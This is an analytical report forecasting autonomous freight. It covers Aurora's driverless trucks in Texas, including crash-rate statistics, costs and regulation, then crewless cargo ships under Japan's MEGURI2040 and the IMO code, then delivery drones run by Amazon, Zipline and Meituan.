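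A couple of weeks after Aurora launched its driverless service, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer back in the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). The observer wasn't supposed to drive, and Aurora kept counting the miles as driverless. But a person at the wheel could presumably have taken control, so most of Aurora's miles before July 2026 don't show that the trucks can run without one. In July Aurora resumed runs without observers, using tractors from a different maker, International.

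### How a driverless truck delivers a load

In the simplest arrangement, a human driver brings a trailer to a depot near the highway. Staff inspect the driverless truck and hitch the trailer to it, and the truck drives itself to a depot near the destination, where another human driver takes over. The human drivers handle the crowded streets and awkward loading docks. Aurora's trucks also drive on some ordinary roads, including seven miles to and from the highway in Houston. The company is extending its routes to customers' own warehouses, which would save the cost of the drivers at each end.

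The truck combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Aurora's long-range lidar also measures how fast an object is moving, from the change in frequency of the returning light. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives the new version a range of one kilometer, or more than 34 seconds of warning at highway speed. A loaded truck can stop from 65 miles an hour in well under 200 meters, so the extra range mostly gives it time to identify distant objects and change lanes early.

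If something goes wrong, the truck should pull over somewhere safe. Remote staff can send it guidance but don't steer it, and Aurora sends someone out to fix a burst tire. On some longer routes, a roadside specialist rides in the back seat to deal with such problems. Transport Topics reports that these specialists don't monitor the driving. Even so, a trip with a paid employee on board saves much less labor than one without.

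People also load the trucks, inspect them and deal with customers. In May 2026, Aurora had only recently begun supervised tests of refueling at truck stops and passing through weigh stations, which are routine tasks for human drivers.

Weather limits where the trucks can go. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) explains that its trucks at first drove only by day and in clear conditions. They began driving at night in July 2025. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) covered dust storms and planned for rain and high wind by January 2026. In spring 2026 the company was still preparing software for heavier rain and the most complicated roadworks. All its driverless routes are in the warm southern United States, so ice and snow would be a new problem. They hide lane markings, coat sensors and make a truck much harder to stop.

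### The fleets at the end of 2026

Aurora's trucks had covered 100,000 miles without a human driving by early October 2025, 250,000 by January 2026 and 370,000 by April. Paxton gives 440,000 as of June. The pace fell from roughly 45,000 miles a month over the winter to about 35,000 in the spring. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company reached ten driverless trucks in December and then deliberately cut the number while it prepared the new model.

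Aurora says that the trucks it runs for one customer, Werner, each average more than 4,000 miles a week, or over 225,000 a year. At that rate, two trucks could have driven all the driverless miles of spring 2026. Growing from that level to 200 trucks by December would be a very large increase, though the factory plans allow for it. In its July results, Aurora (2026) expected Roush, the firm that fits the equipment, to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. Transport Topics gave a later date, the end of the year, for the same rate of about 20 trucks a week. If Roush started from zero in late July and increased production steadily to 20 trucks a week by late December, it would build about 220. That leaves little room for delay, and each truck also needs a customer, a route and a depot.

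Aurora's routes connect five pairs of cities: Dallas to Houston, Dallas to Laredo, Fort Worth to El Paso, Fort Worth to Phoenix, and El Paso to Phoenix. Transport Topics counts ten routes because it counts each direction separately.

Aurora's rivals are behind it on public highways. Kodiak runs trucks with empty cabs for an oilfield company in West Texas, largely on private roads. *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (Hays, 2026) reported in September that the company aimed to launch its first unsupervised highway truck by the end of the year. Torc, which belongs to Daimler Truck, has planned a commercial launch for 2027. Volvo already carries freight between Dallas and Houston with people supervising, and plans to remove them in the first quarter of 2027. Volvo's trucks use Aurora's driving system, so the two companies' dates are not independent forecasts,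 and a serious fault in the system would stop both fleets.

Some Chinese companies, including Pony.ai and DiDi's KargoBot, have worked on convoys in which a person rides in the first truck and several driverless trucks follow. With four followers, one driver does the work of five. The followers' task is also easier, because they can copy a truck that has just driven the same stretch of road. But a convoy that size needs five loads going to the same place at the same time, which suits coal and containers better than parcels. China also has thousands of small driverless delivery vans, but they do a different job from a 40-ton truck.

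### How many miles would show that the trucks are safe?

Aurora reports no collisions "attributed" to its driving system in 440,000 miles, but that distance is far too short to estimate its rate of fatal crashes.

In 2022, large trucks in the United States drove about 330 billion miles, and about 5,800 of them were in fatal crashes. That is about 1.8 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Long highway trips are probably somewhat safer per mile than truck driving in general, so a rate of 1.5 is a reasonable benchmark for driverless trucks to beat.

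If the true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

chance of no fatal crash = e^(−rn)

If a fleet has r fatal crashes per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(-rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the human rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles would take 200 million miles without a fatal crash. After 440,000 such miles, the upper limit is about 680 per 100 million, or about 450 times the human rate.

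At 225,000 miles each, 200 trucks would drive 45 million miles a year and take about four and a half years to reach 200 million. They would also have to avoid any fatal crash over that distance. Trucks exactly as safe as human drivers would be in about three fatal crashes, and even trucks twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of avoiding one. After one fatal crash, the fleet would need about 316 million miles to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

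Less serious crashes happen more often, so they can reveal a problem sooner:

| Kind of crash | Rough human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash reported to police | 1.5 | 2 million | 16 days |
| Crash with an injury | 0.35 | 8.6 million | 10 weeks |
| Fatal crash | 0.015 | 200 million | 4.4 years |

Even by the easiest of these tests, Aurora's record up to June proves little, because human drivers would have had about an even chance of covering 440,000 miles without a police-reported crash. The human figures also include crashes that were someone else's fault, so a fair comparison would count every collision involving an Aurora truck and note its severity and location.

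A good record on minor crashes would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how often automated trucks cause fatal ones. An automated truck never gets tired or looks at a phone, so it may avoid most of the minor crashes that people cause. It could still make a rare mistake that a person wouldn't, such as failing to recognize an overturned trailer at night.

A larger fleet would collect the evidence faster. If Aurora had 200 trucks at the end of 2026 and doubled the number every year, it would pass 200 million miles around the end of 2028. But it would have 800 trucks by then, before anyone could know whether they were as safe as human drivers. If they were exactly as safe, the first 200 would be in a fatal crash about once every 18 months. Regulators and customers will therefore probably have to decide how to react to a fatal crash long before the statistics are clear.

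### Does a driverless truck save money?

Running a truck in the United States cost about $2.26 a mile in 2024, including about $1 for the driver's pay and benefits, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (中财网, 2026) reports that Aurora wants more than $2 a mile when it provides the truck and insurance, and at least $0.85 when the customer owns the truck and subscribes only to the driving system. A subscriber would save at most 15 cents a mile on the driver, before paying for any extra inspections or depot staff.

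The larger saving could come from keeping the truck moving. Federal rules allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour rest. Driving the more than 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes over 15 hours, according to Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments* (2025), so one person needs at least 25 hours for the trip. A driverless truck can make it without the rest.

Suppose a tractor costs $40,000 a year to own, regardless of mileage. At 100,000 miles a year that is 40 cents a mile, and at 225,000 it is 18 cents. The real saving is smaller, because a truck that drives more wears out sooner. Aurora designed its new equipment to last a million miles, which is less than four and a half years at 225,000 miles a year. The owner also has to find loads in both directions at all hours. The legal limit on a driver's hours hardly matters on a 200-mile trip, so being exempt from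 it helps less on short routes.

Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. It expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, but planned to spend $190 million to $220 million in cash each quarter of 2026. A subscribed truck driving 225,000 miles a year at $0.85 a mile would earn Aurora about $190,000. Aurora would need about 4,200 such trucks to cover roughly $800 million of yearly spending, even if serving them cost nothing.

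According to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles, Eyes 200 Trucks*, Aurora expects that in 2028 it will take in more cash than it spends. If its fleet only doubled each year, it would have 800 trucks at the end of 2028, so the company must be counting on faster growth, much lower spending, or both. Aurora had nearly $1.2 billion at the end of June, enough to last until about the end of 2027 at its planned rate of spending, so it will probably have to raise more money before then.

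### What the law allows

No general federal rule forbids driverless trucks, but many rules are written as if every truck has a driver. For example, the driver of a stopped truck must set out warning triangles or flares around it. In December 2024 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, refused to let Waymo and Aurora use flashing beacons on the cab instead (FMCSA, 2024). This left driverless trucks with no obvious way to comply.

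The regulator later changed its position. By April 2026 Aurora was using beacons under a temporary waiver that Kodiak also used (CCJ, *Trucking news and briefs for Thursday, April 16, 2026*, 2026). In October the FMCSA granted a five-year exemption (Garner-Bunch, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, 2026). A group representing independent truckers questions whether beacons are as safe as triangles, since a triangle placed well behind a truck warns drivers before they reach the truck.

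That settles one rule until 2031. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) lists others that the FMCSA still has to adapt, including those on drivers' qualifications, working hours and roadside inspections. The Department of Transportation published a national strategy in September, but it changes no regulations. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) describes the timing of the new rules as uncertain and notes that states keep their authority over licensing and traffic law. A bill described in FreightWaves' *DOT moves to clear the road for self-driving trucks* would exempt fully autonomous trucks from rules on working hours and drug tests.

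In 2026, California changed its rules to allow heavy driverless trucks, which it had long kept off its roads. Companies must first test there with a driver on board, and as of July, Aurora had applied to begin testing but had not started. The state matters because much of the freight entering the country comes through its ports.

European rules allow driverless trucks in principle, but on a small scale. Germany has permitted driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, and the European Union set technical requirements in 2022 that cover vehicles running between hubs. Each country still decides where the vehicles may drive, so routes across several borders are difficult. Britain passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2024 and plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. In China, companies have relied mainly on permits from cities and provinces, so a truck that can legally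 run driverless in one place may need a safety driver in the next.

Rules now look less likely than technology or money to delay the first few thousand driverless trucks in the United States. That could change quickly after a bad crash, especially since the warning-beacon exemption is temporary.

### How fast could the fleet grow?

If a fleet of 200 driverless trucks doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 205,000 at the end of 2036. That would be only 7% of the country's tractor-trailers, but if each driverless truck covered 225,000 miles a year, together they would drive about 46 billion miles, nearly a quarter of the roughly 195 billion that American tractor-trailers drive now. If they averaged 125,000 miles, the share would be about 13%.

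Driving a tenth of all those miles would take about 87,000 trucks at the higher figure. The date depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth from 200 trucks | Trucks at the end of 2030 | Trucks at the end of 2036 | A tenth of tractor-trailer miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 11,500 | End of 2041 |
| 100% | 3,200 | 205,000 | Autumn 2035 |
| 150% | 7,800 | 1.9 million | Summer 2033 |

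If the fleet grew by 150% a year, it could drive more than twice as many miles in 2036 as all tractor-trailers do today, so growth would have to slow well before then. Even doubling every year for a decade would be extraordinary for a business that builds heavy machines. For comparison, SpaceX's cumulative Falcon 9 launches grew by about 38% a year. At that rate, 200 trucks would become about 5,000 by the end of 2036.

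Growth could be faster than doubling in the first year or two. Volvo plans to build hundreds of driverless trucks in 2027. The trucking company Hirschbach has signed a memorandum to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, with deliveries starting that year, but as of the spring the two companies had not signed a binding contract. In October Aurora forecast that its 2027 revenue would be 150% higher than in late 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). If "late 2026" means the planned rate of $80 million a year, the forecast is $200 million. To earn that, Aurora would need an average of roughly 500 to 850 trucks, depending on how many customers subscribe and how many buy the full service.

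Truck production is unlikely to be the main limit in the longer run. Americans buy roughly 200,000 heavy trucks or more in a normal year, so 87,000 is less than half a year's sales. Routes are a bigger constraint. Early in 2026, Aurora estimated that the lanes it was opening carried 3.6 billion miles of truck traffic a year, less than 2% of the national total. Even if it won every load on those lanes, it would still be far from a tenth of the total. The company thinks it will be able to serve 60 billion miles by 2028, including California. That would require depots, maintenance and permission in many new places, and Aurora would then have to win about a third of the business to reach a tenth of the national total.

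### Which truck forecasts hold up?

Forecasts of regular driverless service on southern American highways in 2027 look sound. Aurora already sells it, and at least one of Kodiak, Volvo and Torc will probably do so by the end of that year. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. They may also be roughly right about the driving, but nobody will be able to confirm it that year, because the fatal-crash statistics won't exist and the largest operator will still be losing money.

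The figures support a forecast of a few thousand driverless trucks in 2030, perhaps as many as ten thousand, driving about 1% or less of the country's tractor-trailer miles. Their share could be far higher on some routes, such as Dallas to Houston. To carry a tenth of American freight by 2030, the fleet would have to grow more than fourfold every year from 2026, which is far faster than any of the production plans provide for.

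The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2024 that driverless trucks would make up about 13% of heavy trucks on American roads in 2035. In a fleet of 3 million, that is 390,000 trucks, so the number would have to grow from 200 by about 130% a year for nine years. Driving a tenth of truck miles by 2035 would take fewer driverless trucks, because each one drives so far, but their number would still have to double every year for almost nine years. That is possible but less likely than not. A few percent of miles by 2035 and a tenth around 2040 fits better with how other heavy machines have spread.

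The size of the driverless fleet at the end of 2027 will be a good early test. If American operators have 1,000 trucks running by then with nobody in the cab, the fleet would have to grow by 75% a year to reach a tenth of the miles by the end of 2035. If they have 300, it would have to double every year.

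## When will cargo ships sail without a crew?

Some trucks in Texas now run with empty cabs, but the best-known autonomous cargo ships all still seem to carry people. Several can follow a route, avoid other vessels and dock without anyone touching the controls. This makes the crew's work easier and has reduced the number of people on some ships. Removing the last few people is harder, because crews also repair engines, fight fires and rescue sailors from other ships.

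### What Rolls-Royce and Yara promised

In June 2016 Rolls-Royce, which then made ship equipment as well as jet engines, published a white paper on autonomous shipping with its research partners. The company's head of marine innovation, Oskar Levander, said a remote-controlled ship would be in commercial use by the end of the decade (Hutt, *Remote-controlled and crewless*, 2016). According to Ship Technology, the company's longer timetable was smaller crews in 2020, remote-controlled coastal ships with nobody aboard by 2025, and fully autonomous ocean-going ships by 2035.

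In a June 2017 demonstration, Rolls-Royce steered a 28-meter tug around Copenhagen harbor by remote control, with a crew on board in case something went wrong. In RCR Wireless' *Autonomous ships will launch before planes and cars, says Rolls-Royce*, a company representative predicted that autonomous vessels would be common on short sea voyages by 2025. Rolls-Royce missed both the 2020 date for commercial service and the 2025 date for coastal ships. A company slide from March 2019 gave one date as "202x", with the x "subject to regulation" (Rolls-Royce, 2019). That year Rolls-Royce sold its commercial marine business to the Norwegian company Kongsberg.

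Kongsberg was already supplying the technology for the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric ship that the fertilizer company Yara ordered in 2017. The ship can carry 120 containers and sails about 13 kilometers along the Norwegian coast, between a factory and the port of Brevik.

| When the forecast was made | Expected date of autonomous operation |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 2020 |
| By early 2020 | 2022 |
| 2021 | About 2024, after two years of tests |
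| About 2023 | Within two years |

The first date comes from Kongsberg and the second from Maritime Business World, which reported in 2020 that the companies had paused the project. In 2021 Kongsberg expected the ship to be certified as autonomous at the end of testing. The last date comes from the project leader, quoted in Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* about a year and a half after the ship entered service in 2022.

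The *Yara Birkeland* carries freight, and its crew has shrunk. It started with five people, according to Kongsberg, which says the law requires someone on the bridge at all times. By spring 2024 the crew was down to three, and the chief engineer was due to move ashore that July (Cain and Amani, *New Roadmap from IMO for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2024). The crew doesn't seem to have shrunk further since then. The *Marit*, a similar ship that crosses the Oslofjord, still had two people on board in July 2026 while it waited for final approval (Krogness, *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*).

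### Ships that steer themselves with people on board

Japan has gone furthest in putting autonomous navigation into ordinary service. Its MEGURI2040 project, which the Nippon Foundation leads and mostly pays for, has fitted four ships with systems that can handle a voyage without human intervention under set conditions.

| Ship | Type | Route | Approved as autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry | Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
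| *Genbu* | Container ship, 135 meters | Kobe to Tokyo | January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Ship for trucks and trailers, 174 meters | Hitachi to Kushiro | February 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 65 meters | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) misleadingly describes the operations as "crewless". A photograph in the foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) shows a crew member watching the screens on the *Genbu*'s bridge at night. The passenger ferry keeps an experienced crew who can take over in an emergency, according to the foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*.

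Satoru Kuwahara, the project's director, explains in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) that the foundation originally wanted completely unmanned ships. The project settled on an unmanned bridge, with people elsewhere on board who take over when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. A typical small coastal ship has six people who stand watch in pairs, plus a chief engineer and a second engineer. Kuwahara thinks the system could replace one person in each pair and the chief engineer could work from a center on shore, which would reduce the jobs on board from eight to four.

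The foundation's goal for 2040 also has two versions. One is to make half of Japan's coastal fleet crewless. The other, in *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026), is for autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping. Japan could meet the second with crews still aboard every ship. Three of the four MEGURI2040 ships are older vessels fitted with new equipment, so owners could adopt autonomous navigation without waiting for new ships.

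China's *Zhi Fei* was the first ship to complete a fully autonomous, end-to-end container voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), though it may have had people on board. Most recent projects only assist the officers on the bridge, but Polaris Shipping is studying an unmanned bridge for the open ocean (The Maritime Executive, *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*). NYK has chosen a new car carrier for trials of the Japanese system, which the crew will supervise.

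Most vessels that operate with nobody on board are small and don't carry cargo. *Reach Remote 1*, for example, is 24 meters long and inspects the seabed under remote control. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, describes surveying and inspection as the more immediate market, and crewless cargo ships on the ocean as a longer-term challenge. A survey vessel can be much smaller if it doesn't need cabins, but a cargo ship still needs room for its cargo.

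### A voluntary code until at least 2032

In May 2026 the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted its code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, which took effect on July 1. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume), according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The *Mikage*, at 749, is above that minimum.

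The code is goal-based. It sets out what a ship must be able to do, such as keep track of everything it needs to navigate safely, and leaves the choice of equipment to the designer. Owners must assess the risks of each design. The human master stays responsible even when ashore and must be able to intervene. The code also applies to single functions, so a ship with a full crew can use it for an automated lookout (DNV, *IMO MSC 111*, 2026).

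For now the code is voluntary. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, can use the code to approve the ship and certify the shore center that controls it. Countries can also set rules for voyages within their own waters, as Japan has done. But a flag state can't oblige other countries to let the ship in. Friedman explains in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) that the draft resolution urged coastal states to admit ships if those states were satisfied that the ships met the code. A crewless ship sailing between two countries would therefore need both to agree, and it would still have to comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea.

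The draft code that Friedman examined required a minimum number of people on board for safety, and she doubts that full autonomy is compatible with the code's requirement for human oversight. The IMO, however, says the code is for ships with "little or no human crew", so a crew of zero must be possible in some cases. Flag states will probably have to decide which ships can sail without a crew.

The IMO plans to start developing a mandatory version of its code for autonomous ships in 2028, adopt it by July 1, 2030, and bring it into force on January 1, 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The Maritime Executive reported that the code could become mandatory as early as 2028, but the IMO's *Autonomous shipping* confirms that work on the mandatory version is only due to start that year.

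Even 2032 may be too early for the mandatory code. The IMO once planned to adopt the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and make it mandatory by 2028, according to Cain and Amani. The first date slipped by almost two years and the second by four. Another four-year delay would put the mandatory code in 2036. The IMO did meet the May 2026 date it set in December 2024. But DNV describes 2032 as the earliest date and notes that the IMO accepted that it might have to revisit the timetable.

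### What the crew does besides steering

Engines break down. When Mobility Engineering's *Rolls-Royce Sets Sail with Autonomous Ship Technology* discussed the problem, a Rolls-Royce representative said that a ship crossing an ocean would have to work for weeks without human intervention. Suppose that faults needing someone with tools occur at random, at the average rates shown below. The formula used for fatal truck crashes then gives the chance of completing a voyage without one:

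| Voyage | One fault every 30 days | One every 300 days | One every 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 day | 97% | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| 5 days | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 20 days | 51% | 94% | 99% |

These fault rates are invented, but they show why the first crewless routes will be short. A machine too unreliable for a 20-day crossing could be good enough for a fjord, where an engineer can reach it by boat the same day. Batteries and electric motors also need less attention than a large diesel engine. Ocean ships could carry spare engines and pumps, but these cost money and take up space.

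Fire is a more complicated case. In October 2026 the crew of the container ship *Espirito Santo Express* reportedly abandoned it after a fire in the South Atlantic and left it adrift (Ship & Bunker, *Boxship En Route to Santos Catches Fire*, 2026). All of them were safe, but nobody would have been in danger on a ship without a crew. But crews also put out small fires that never make the news. Without a crew, a sealed engine room could be flooded with gas without the risk of trapping anyone, but a burning container in the middle of a stack would be harder to deal with.

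A ship also needs someone to free a jammed anchor or catch a rope from a tug. The Maritime Executive predicts that suppliers will need years to develop anchors and towing gear that work without a crew. Most autonomous navigation systems also can't yet interpret sound signals or a radio call from another ship.

Ships have a duty to help people in distress and are often the nearest help. On November 11, 2026, a bulk carrier rescued 15 people from a Russian cargo ship off Egypt, according to gCaptain's *Russian Cargo Ship Feared Sunk Near Egypt After Crew Rescued* (2026). A crewless ship could pass on the distress call, stay nearby and perhaps release a life raft, but it couldn't easily lift an exhausted sailor out of the water. A few crewless ships would make little difference, but if most ships on a remote route had no crew, sailors on the others would be less likely to be rescued.

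The 2016 white paper warned that hackers could hold a ship for ransom or run it aground on purpose. A crew can disconnect the computer and steer by hand, but attackers may cut a shore center off from the ship. Ships also need a plan for an ordinary loss of signal. The white paper's options included stopping or sailing to a safe place, but it acknowledged that stopping might not work in a narrow, busy channel in bad weather (The Maritime Executive, *Rolls-Royce*, 2016). In Roland Berger's *Autonomous shipping industry survey 2025* (2025), 28% of respondents considered connected infrastructure the most significant barrier, slightly more than the 26% who chose uncertain regulation.

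### Would it save money?

A large ship has surprisingly few people on board for the amount it carries, so their wages make up a small part of its costs. The figures below are invented but roughly realistic:

| | Large ocean ship | Small coastal ship |
|---|---|---|
| Containers carried | 15,000 | 120 |
| All costs per day, including fuel and the ship itself | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Crew costs per day | $4,000 | $2,000 |
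| Crew's share of costs | 5% | 25% |
| Crew cost per container per day | $0.27 | $17 |

Removing the large ship's crew would save about $8 per container on a 30-day voyage, before paying for shore staff and extra equipment. Losing another 18 days a year to breakdowns would erase that saving. The small ship has more to gain and would not have to travel as far for repairs.

Removing the last two crew members saves more than their wages, because the ship no longer needs cabins, a kitchen or lifeboats. Rolls-Royce counted on using that space for cargo. But an owner who wants the option of putting a crew back on board has to keep most of these facilities.

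Shore staff reduce the saving from removing the crew. Keeping one seat occupied day and night takes about five people, so a company would save little or nothing if each operator watched only one ship. Krogness describes screens that show only the most important information from several ships until one of them needs help. If several ships get into difficulty at once, another shore team takes over, so the company would need spare staff for storms.

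So far, governments and charities have carried much of the financial risk. The Norwegian state agency Enova gave about $15 million toward the *Yara Birkeland* (Ship Technology). MEGURI2040's two stages cost about 10 billion yen each, and the Nippon Foundation paid more than 80% of each. The foundation says it took on risks that would otherwise have deterred companies, which suggests that shipowners didn't expect a quick profit.

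A shortage of sailors may be a stronger motive for automating ships than saving on wages. Most crew members in Japanese domestic shipping are in their fifties, and Kuwahara says some coastal and passenger ships have already stopped running because their owners can't find enough people. These owners may have to choose between sailing with three people on watch and not sailing at all. The shortage is a good reason to reduce crews but a weaker reason to eliminate them, since working from shore still takes trained people.

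### Which ships could lose their crews by 2036?

Small electric ships on short, fixed routes within one country, such as the *Marit* and the *Yara Birkeland*, are the best candidates to sail without a crew. They have shore control centers and engineers nearby, and their crews are already very small. At least one such ship will more likely than not be carrying freight regularly with nobody on board by 2030, although people expected that of the *Yara Birkeland* by 2020. By 2036 there could be dozens, mostly in fjords, harbors and other sheltered waters where governments want to help. River barges are another possibility, because help is close if one breaks down. A barge sailed autonomously through the port of Rotterdam in 2026, as The Maritime Executive reports in *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*.

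Ships on longer coastal routes will probably still carry crews, but smaller ones. Japan's transport ministry wants the conditions for full commercial use of autonomous ships in place by about 2030. A few ships like the *Genbu* might then sail without a crew on quiet routes by 2036, but half the coastal fleet is very unlikely to be crewless even by 2040. Half of domestic shipping could plausibly use autonomous navigation by then.

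A crewless ocean crossing by 2036 is possible as a demonstration, perhaps with a crew boarding near each port, but regular service is unlikely. Rolls-Royce's date of 2035 is less than four years after the mandatory code takes effect, even if the code is on time. A shipowner would have to order, build, test and insure the ship in that period, or risk ordering it earlier. Cargo ships also commonly last 20 to 30 years, so many of the ships that will be at sea in 2036 already exist. Tankers will probably be among the last to change, because a mistake could cause a huge spill. *The Future of MASS* (2024), from IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other aids to navigation, found the industry cautious about them.

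Many ocean ships have left their engine rooms unattended at night for decades, with an engineer asleep nearby who gets up if an alarm sounds. By 2036, some ships may also leave their bridges unattended at night, with someone on call to respond to alarms.

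## When will drones carry freight routinely?

Small drones already deliver tens of thousands of meals and parcels a day, mostly in the United States and China. Uncrewed planes that can lift a ton have flown mainly in tests and military service, so they need a separate forecast.

### What Amazon promised

Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, presented the company's delivery drones on American television in December 2013. *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he predicted deliveries could start within four to five years, but *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise* (Bishop, 2026) reports that he called them "at least" four or five years away. Amazon didn't start regular deliveries to American customers until late 2022, which was about four years too late for the first version of his forecast but consistent with the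 second, which set no latest date.

Amazon's current goal is also ambiguous. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives it as 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, while Axios' *Uber and Zipline target one million Uber Eats drone deliveries per day* (2026) gives 500 million packages by the end of the decade, which could be a cumulative total. By August 2026, Amazon had made hundreds of thousands of drone deliveries that year.

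### How much drones carry now

| Operator | Deliveries so far | Recent pace | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline | Over 2.7 million by August 2026 | About 4,300 a day | United States, Japan and several African countries |
| Wing, owned by Google's parent company | Over 1 million by September 2026 | Not published | Nearly 20 American markets |
| Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company | Over 1 million by June 2026 | About 1,200 a day | Chinese cities and Dubai |
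| Amazon | Hundreds of thousands in 2026 | Thousands a day | 11 American sites and one in England |

Zipline's pace of about one delivery every 20 seconds comes from eWeek's *Uber Bets on Zipline Drones to Reach 1 Million Deliveries a Day*. Meituan's pace is an average for the first half of 2026, based on the totals in Yicai's *Meituan's Drone Delivery Infrastructure Goes Into Commercial Service* and IT之家's *美团无人机低空物流配送服务累计完成订单超 100 万单* (2026).

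Wing and Zipline fly Walmart's drone deliveries, so Walmart's count overlaps with theirs. Walmart (2026) announced its millionth drone delivery in May, with 40% of the total coming from a single quarter. By late August it was approaching two million, which implies up to 12,000 a day over the summer. With Amazon and the smaller operators included, American drones probably make at most about 20,000 deliveries a day.

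Zipline estimates that Americans receive 5.5 billion "instant" deliveries a year, not counting those by Amazon, UPS and FedEx. Twenty thousand drone deliveries a day is about one for every 750 of those. Amazon delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States, so 5,000 by drone would be one in 4,000. Even if every American delivery drone carried five pounds on every trip, three large trucks could carry a day's deliveries.

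The busiest operator by parcels may be SF Express, a Chinese courier company. 陆涵之 (2026) reports in *美团上海低空航网落地* that SF moves nearly 30,000 drone shipments a day around Hong Kong and Shenzhen, on more than a thousand flights. Each flight must therefore carry a batch of parcels, perhaps as many as 30, presumably between SF's own stations. This is closer to ordinary freight than delivering a meal to a customer's home, but the volume is still tiny. Chinese couriers handled about 175 billion parcels in 2024, or roughly 16,000 for every one that SF now sends by drone.

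### Weight, distance and weather

Amazon's drones carry up to five pounds (2.3 kilograms). Each site serves about 175 square miles, a circle with a radius of about 7.5 miles, according to Greenawalt's *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (2026). GlobeSt's *Walmart Expands Drone Deliveries to Reach Millions More Shoppers* (2026) puts Wing's range at up to six miles. A Zipline fact sheet lists a ten-mile radius for the company's newer model with six to eight pounds on board.

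Batteries are a large part of what limits drones' range and payload. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover is proportional to weight^1.5, so doubling a drone's weight requires about 2.8 times the power. A bigger battery supplies more energy but adds weight. Wings reduce the power needed on the way, but the drone still has to hover while it lowers a parcel. Larger drones can do better. Shenzhen Government Online's *100-km range, 15-kg payload* (2026) describes one with a 15-kilogram payload and a 100-kilometer range.

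Five pounds is enough for many purchases. Amazon says more than 60% of the items its customers buy most often are eligible for drone delivery. But a family's weekly groceries would take several flights, and DoorDash still uses human couriers for large orders and apartment buildings.

Meituan's current drone can fly in moderate rain, snow and winds of up to level 6, or about 30 miles an hour, according to TechNode's *Meituan secures China's first nationwide drone delivery license* (2025). Amazon, however, found that dust in Phoenix could interfere with a sensor that measures its drones' height.

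Noise may limit drones more than weather does. Amazon says its current model makes half as much noise as its earlier ones, but some residents still complain. *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) takes its title from the backlash in Michigan. People near a launch site hear the most noise, since a site making 1,000 deliveries in a 12-hour day would have a drone leaving or returning about every 22 seconds.

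### What a delivery costs

Meituan once needed two people to watch each drone. One person can now watch 50, according to RFID世界网's *外卖员将迎来失业潮？* (2026). An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a supervisor costs $30 an hour, each drone makes two deliveries an hour, and everything else (the aircraft, repairs, batteries, packing and the launch site) comes to $6 a delivery:

| Drones per supervisor | Supervision per delivery | Total per delivery |
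|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | $21.00 |
| 10 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| 50 | $0.30 | $6.30 |

A courier who costs $25 an hour, car included, and makes three deliveries an hour costs about $8.30 per delivery. A drone delivery costs far more than that if each drone has its own supervisor, and slightly less if one supervisor oversees ten. Beyond that point, more automation hardly lowers the cost, and the operator has to make the aircraft cheaper or keep them busier.

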